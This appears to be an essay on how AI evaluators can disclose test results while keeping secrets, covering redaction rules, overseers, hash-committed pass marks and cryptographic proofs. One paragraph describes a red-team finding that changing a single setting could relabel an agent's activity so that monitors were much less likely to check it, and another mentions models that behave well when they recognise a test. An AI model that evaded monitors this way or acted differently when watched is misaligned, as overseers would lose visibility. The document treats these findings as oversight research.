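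A deadline is much weaker if nobody enforces it. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, usually within a year of finishing. In 2020 DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* that sponsors had met the deadline for only 41 percent of 4,209 trials, and had ever posted results for only 64 percent. The government could have fined sponsors who missed the deadline but had not done so. The researchers could at least count the missing results, because the register listed the trials.

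### Different reports for different readers

An evaluator can also publish a summary immediately and keep the sensitive material in a restricted annex. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, explains how to divide the two in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by members of an international network of government evaluators. It recommends openness by default and says evaluators should publish at least the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflict of interest.

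The uncertainty matters most when a score is close to a limit. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly could plausibly score from 74 to 89 percent on similar questions, so another model that scores 87 percent may be no better. By the same calculation, a model that completes 27 of 100 simulated attacks could plausibly complete roughly 19 to 36 percent of similar ones. If the limit is 30 percent, a summary that reported only a pass would not show how close the result was.

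ISED would not publish data sets with dangerous contents, successful attack methods, or test questions that developers could train on. Evaluators can instead describe how they built and checked the data, and perhaps write some harmless sample questions. ISED would also give three audiences different levels of detail. In the hypothetical cyberattack case, the public would learn that the model had completed most of the attack and how sure the institute was. Governments and oversight bodies could also see which steps it had completed. The developer would get the full record, because it has to fix the problem.

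This guidance is much better on how to report a test than on which tests to report. ISED's minimum does not include the pass mark or the reasons for a release decision, so readers of a report that follows it could still be unable to judge whether a launch was sensible. Readers of the summary also can't tell whether the annex contradicts it. Someone who has read both has to be free to consult an expert and then say whether they conflict. Members of the German parliament could not do this after visiting the TTIP reading rooms.

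A standard form would make omissions from the public version easier to spot. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that software fills in from existing public records, because evaluators have seldom adopted forms they must complete by hand. The card traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4 percent on "MATH" to a particular set of advanced questions within a larger family of tests. It also flags missing settings and gaps in the documentation, and shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score and whether two scores are comparable. Researchers and policymakers see different views of the same record.

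When Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 published results, they found that 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. They also found that 98.2 percent of the pairings of model and test had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold about half the time.

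Most of these were ordinary published tests, and the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words is hardly sensitive. Much of what is missing from public reports therefore seems to have been left out through carelessness, and evaluators could supply it without releasing any restricted annex. But a card built from public records cannot include unpublished tests.

### Counting models without naming them

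Officials who can't discuss individual models could still publish aggregate figures. For the US framework, they could give the number of models that developers submitted, the number above the classified threshold, the average length of a review, and the number of trusted partners approved. These figures would show whether officials were using the scheme without revealing the threshold or any customer's name.

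Accurate figures can mislead people by what they leave out. For years, official figures showed that the secret American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance had granted more than 99 percent of applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that over one three-month period, the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of cases. The approval figures had left out these changes. Likewise, "one model tested, none delayed" would be accurate in the invented case but would omit the tightened filter. AI testers should count the models that developers changed after a test as well as the launches they postponed.

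Publishing only totals protects companies poorly when few companies are involved. Suppose an institute reports that it tested three models in a quarter and found a serious weakness in one. If two developers announce that their models did not have it, everyone knows which model did. The institute could publish annual totals to make this harder, but then the public would learn about most of the models long after their release. Outsiders also have to trust the count unless an auditor has checked it against the files.

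### Limits on what a developer can cut

California's SB 53 lets developers redact their own reports. When an outside evaluator writes the report, the evaluator and the developer have to agree on who can redact what. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026), by a team led by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes rules for this. It covers outside evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would mainly examine how a developer uses and monitors AI internally, but they could also test unreleased models. Because they see so much confidential material, they need clear rules about publication even more than other evaluators do.

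The paper distinguishes four levels of public disclosure:

1. The evaluators publish nothing, not even that the assessment took place.
2. They name the developer and give the purpose and dates, but no findings.
3. They publish a summary of the main findings, their access, the limitations and their recommendations.
4. They publish a detailed report that adds the methods, evidence and reasoning.

The second level can mislead people into taking a company's participation as evidence that it did well. Charnock and colleagues recommend the fourth level, with a new report at least every three months. The developer would have a limited time to point out factual errors and ask for cuts, and the evaluators would control the final text. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would say whether any cuts were material to their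 conclusions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits. A developer could redact information that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, a security risk, or confidential to a third party. The commercial category is the easiest to abuse. If the two sides disagree about a redaction, they could publish the disagreement, so that readers would at least know which redactions to question.

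Some agreements might also include an exit clause letting a developer block the findings and disclose only the evaluation's purpose and dates. Charnock and colleagues note that this could persuade more companies to take part, but they recommend that developers should not be able to block findings. An exit clause would defeat the redaction rule, since a company that could not cut one bad finding could suppress the whole report.

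Two assessments have tested parts of this approach. In one, a three-week attack on Anthropic's agent monitors in March 2026, METR found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity so that the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR thought this flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. METR also found a bug that had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. But this was a one-off exercise by one person, and METR's public account describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused to fix a problem.

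In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on site at OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, after OpenAI agreed to further visits to resolve questions about earlier drafts. They could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

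The resulting public report was detailed and explained the limits on access and the significance of the redactions. But the terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement. Readers therefore had to trust OpenAI not to redact too much, and a narrow redaction rule is meant to make that trust unnecessary.

A company can ignore even a good report. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious findings to a named senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. This could provide some accountability even for findings too dangerous to publish. They concede that the last step will be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary. Companies may also worry about putting findings in writing, because a court can order them to hand over a private report, as one ordered the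 bank Capital One to do with a report on its data breach.

### Overseers who can read the whole file

Legislative committees and inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American government departments, can read secrets that cannot be published. Sagar objected that they depend on the executive for information. Their record suggests that this dependence is often a serious problem but does not always make their oversight ineffective.

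In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general examined the FBI's secret surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. His staff reviewed more than a million documents, interviewed over 100 witnesses, and found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to the surveillance court. The judges had approved all the applications because they saw only what the FBI and the department's lawyers gave them. The inspector general had the underlying files, and he published most of what he found.

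He had that access partly because Congress had intervened. In 2015 the department's lawyers concluded that he had no general right to certain wiretap, grand jury and credit records. Congress passed a law the following year to strengthen access for inspectors general.

The US Senate's intelligence committee had more trouble when it investigated the CIA's treatment of detainees. The agency provided more than six million pages, but the committee's staff had to read them in a CIA building on computers the agency had set up. In 2010 CIA personnel removed more than 900 documents or pages that the staff could already see. The agency's own inspector general later found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files. The committee still published a summary of more than 500 pages in 2014. In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee ended an inquiry into similar events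 in 2018 because the government would not give it the access it wanted to intelligence officers.

These overseers did best when the law entitled them to original documents and they could question the people involved. They also need protection from dismissal. President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. In September, a judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate the inspectors.

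Inspectors general could examine only part of the US framework for testing AI models. Those at the Commerce Department and the NSA could review their own agencies' work, but the Office of the National Cyber Director is part of the Executive Office of the President, which has no inspector general. The GAO has had trouble getting records there before. In 2001 it asked for records of whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force had met, including people from industry. Cheney refused, the GAO sued, and a judge dismissed the case in 2002 because the head of the GAO lacked standing. A law on AI testing could avoid a similar dispute by naming the overseer and giving it an explicit right to see the threshold, the test results and the list of trusted partners.

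### Auditors who report to the board

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, relies on both internal and external overseers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again. A board committee should receive their reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

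Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. On 3 December the White House announced some deadlines after meeting the companies. According to the statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on boards, saying they "will aim to" have a committee meet by that date to review compliance.

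The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. TNOnline's *EUA* adds that the companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards for the audits. It makes sense to involve the companies because they know their own systems well, but they will help write the tests that they then pay auditors to apply.

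An auditor under the accord could see a company's private reasoning about whether a model is safe enough, which freedom-of-information laws don't reach. The board committee can question managers and demand changes, so it has some features of an accountability forum. But its members are directors of the company, and none of the four layers includes a public report, so the public might never find out if a company ignored its auditor. The signatories could reduce this problem by letting each auditor publish its name, the scope of its work, and the number of serious problems the company had not fixed. The government's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from early October to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). That report gives the government an early chance to describe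 progress.

### Sealing a pass mark before the test

An evaluator may have a good reason to keep a pass mark secret during a test, but outsiders will suspect that it moved the mark after seeing the score. A cryptographic hash can rule this out. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and a tiny change in the text produces a completely different code. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the code for "1" begins 6b86b273 and the code for "2" begins d4735e3a. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unpredictable text from its code or to find two texts with the same code.

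Suppose an institute writes this sentence on 2 March: "Network attack test, 100 runs, alarm if the model completes more than 30." It adds a long random string, computes the hash of the whole text, and publishes only the hash. It also sends the hash to a newspaper or a foreign institute, so that it cannot backdate the record. The sentence is easy to guess, so without the random string anyone could try every limit from 0 to 100 and find the matching hash almost instantly. A string of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

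The model then completes 45 attacks, and the developer launches it anyway. In June the institute publishes the sentence and the random string. Anyone can hash them and compare the result with the code from March. If a minister claims that the limit was really 50, a sentence with that number will not match the code.

The match proves that the institute had written this exact text by 2 March. It doesn't prove that the model really completed 45 attacks, or that 30 was a sensible limit, since the institute could just as easily have sealed 95. A dishonest institute could also seal separate limits of 20, 30, 40 and 50 and reveal only the convenient one, or seal six tests and publish only the one that went well.

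These tricks would be harder if the institute kept a public numbered list with one entry per test and had to open every entry by a set date. People would notice any entries it left sealed. They would still not know about a test it never listed, so an auditor would have to compare the list with the institute's computer logs and its correspondence with developers.

Sealing also works for a threshold that can never be public. The NSA could publish the hash of its classified threshold, and a congressional committee could later read the text in private and confirm that it matched. Citizens would then know that officials had not changed the threshold for a favoured company, without learning what it was. UK AISI already prepares its methods and draft headline claims before a model arrives, so it could seal them with almost no extra work.

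### Proving a score without revealing the model

A hash cannot show what happened during the test. Researchers are working on two ways to show this. One uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. In 2024, South and colleagues described how a developer could prove that a model with a particular fingerprint had achieved a particular score, while keeping the model secret. Customers could then check that they were using the same model.

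These proofs require an enormous amount of computing. Also in 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system could take less than 15 minutes to prove a single calculation by a language model with 13 billion parameters. That was a large advance, but the most capable models are probably much bigger. A hacking test may also involve an agent working for hours with other software, and the proof would have to cover that software too, or evaluators would have to trust it.

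The other approach runs the test inside a processor that hides its contents from the computer's owner and signs a statement identifying the program it ran. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in 2025 and tried it on versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. This approach is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, and it lets the developer and the evaluator hide their material from each other. But people have to trust the hardware. In 2025 other researchers with physical access to machines containing such processors extracted secret keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A developer that hosts the test on its own computers has the same physical access.

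Neither method can fix a badly designed test or detect a model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. For now, both suit small, automated tests better than the expert attacks that produce many of the most worrying findings.

### Which arrangement suits which secret

| Arrangement | Secrets it suits | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Publication after a launch, a repair or a fixed date | That a test took place; results; methods of attack on models the developer can repair | Nobody enforces the deadline, or people have already downloaded the model |
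| Public summary with a restricted annex | Results that rest on dangerous or reusable test material | The summary misleads, and readers of the annex cannot say so |
| Totals without names | Decisions about individual models; the number of early-access partners | There are too few models to hide any of them, or officials count the wrong thing |
| Narrow redaction with a statement of what is material | Trade secrets and security details in an outside evaluator's report | The developer calls embarrassing facts sensitive, or uses an exit clause |
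| Legislators, inspectors general and official auditors with full access | Classified criteria; reasons for government decisions; names of trusted partners | The executive withholds files or dismisses the overseer |
| Company auditors who report to the board | A developer's internal controls and its reasons for a release | The company pays the auditor and ignores the findings, and the public never hears |
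| Hash of the criteria before the test | Pass marks and methods that must stay secret during the test, or permanently if an overseer checks them | The mark is a bad one, or the evaluator leaves tests off the list |
| Zero-knowledge proofs and secure processors | Results of automated tests when the model and the questions must both stay secret | The proof takes too much computing, or the machine's owner breaks into the processor |
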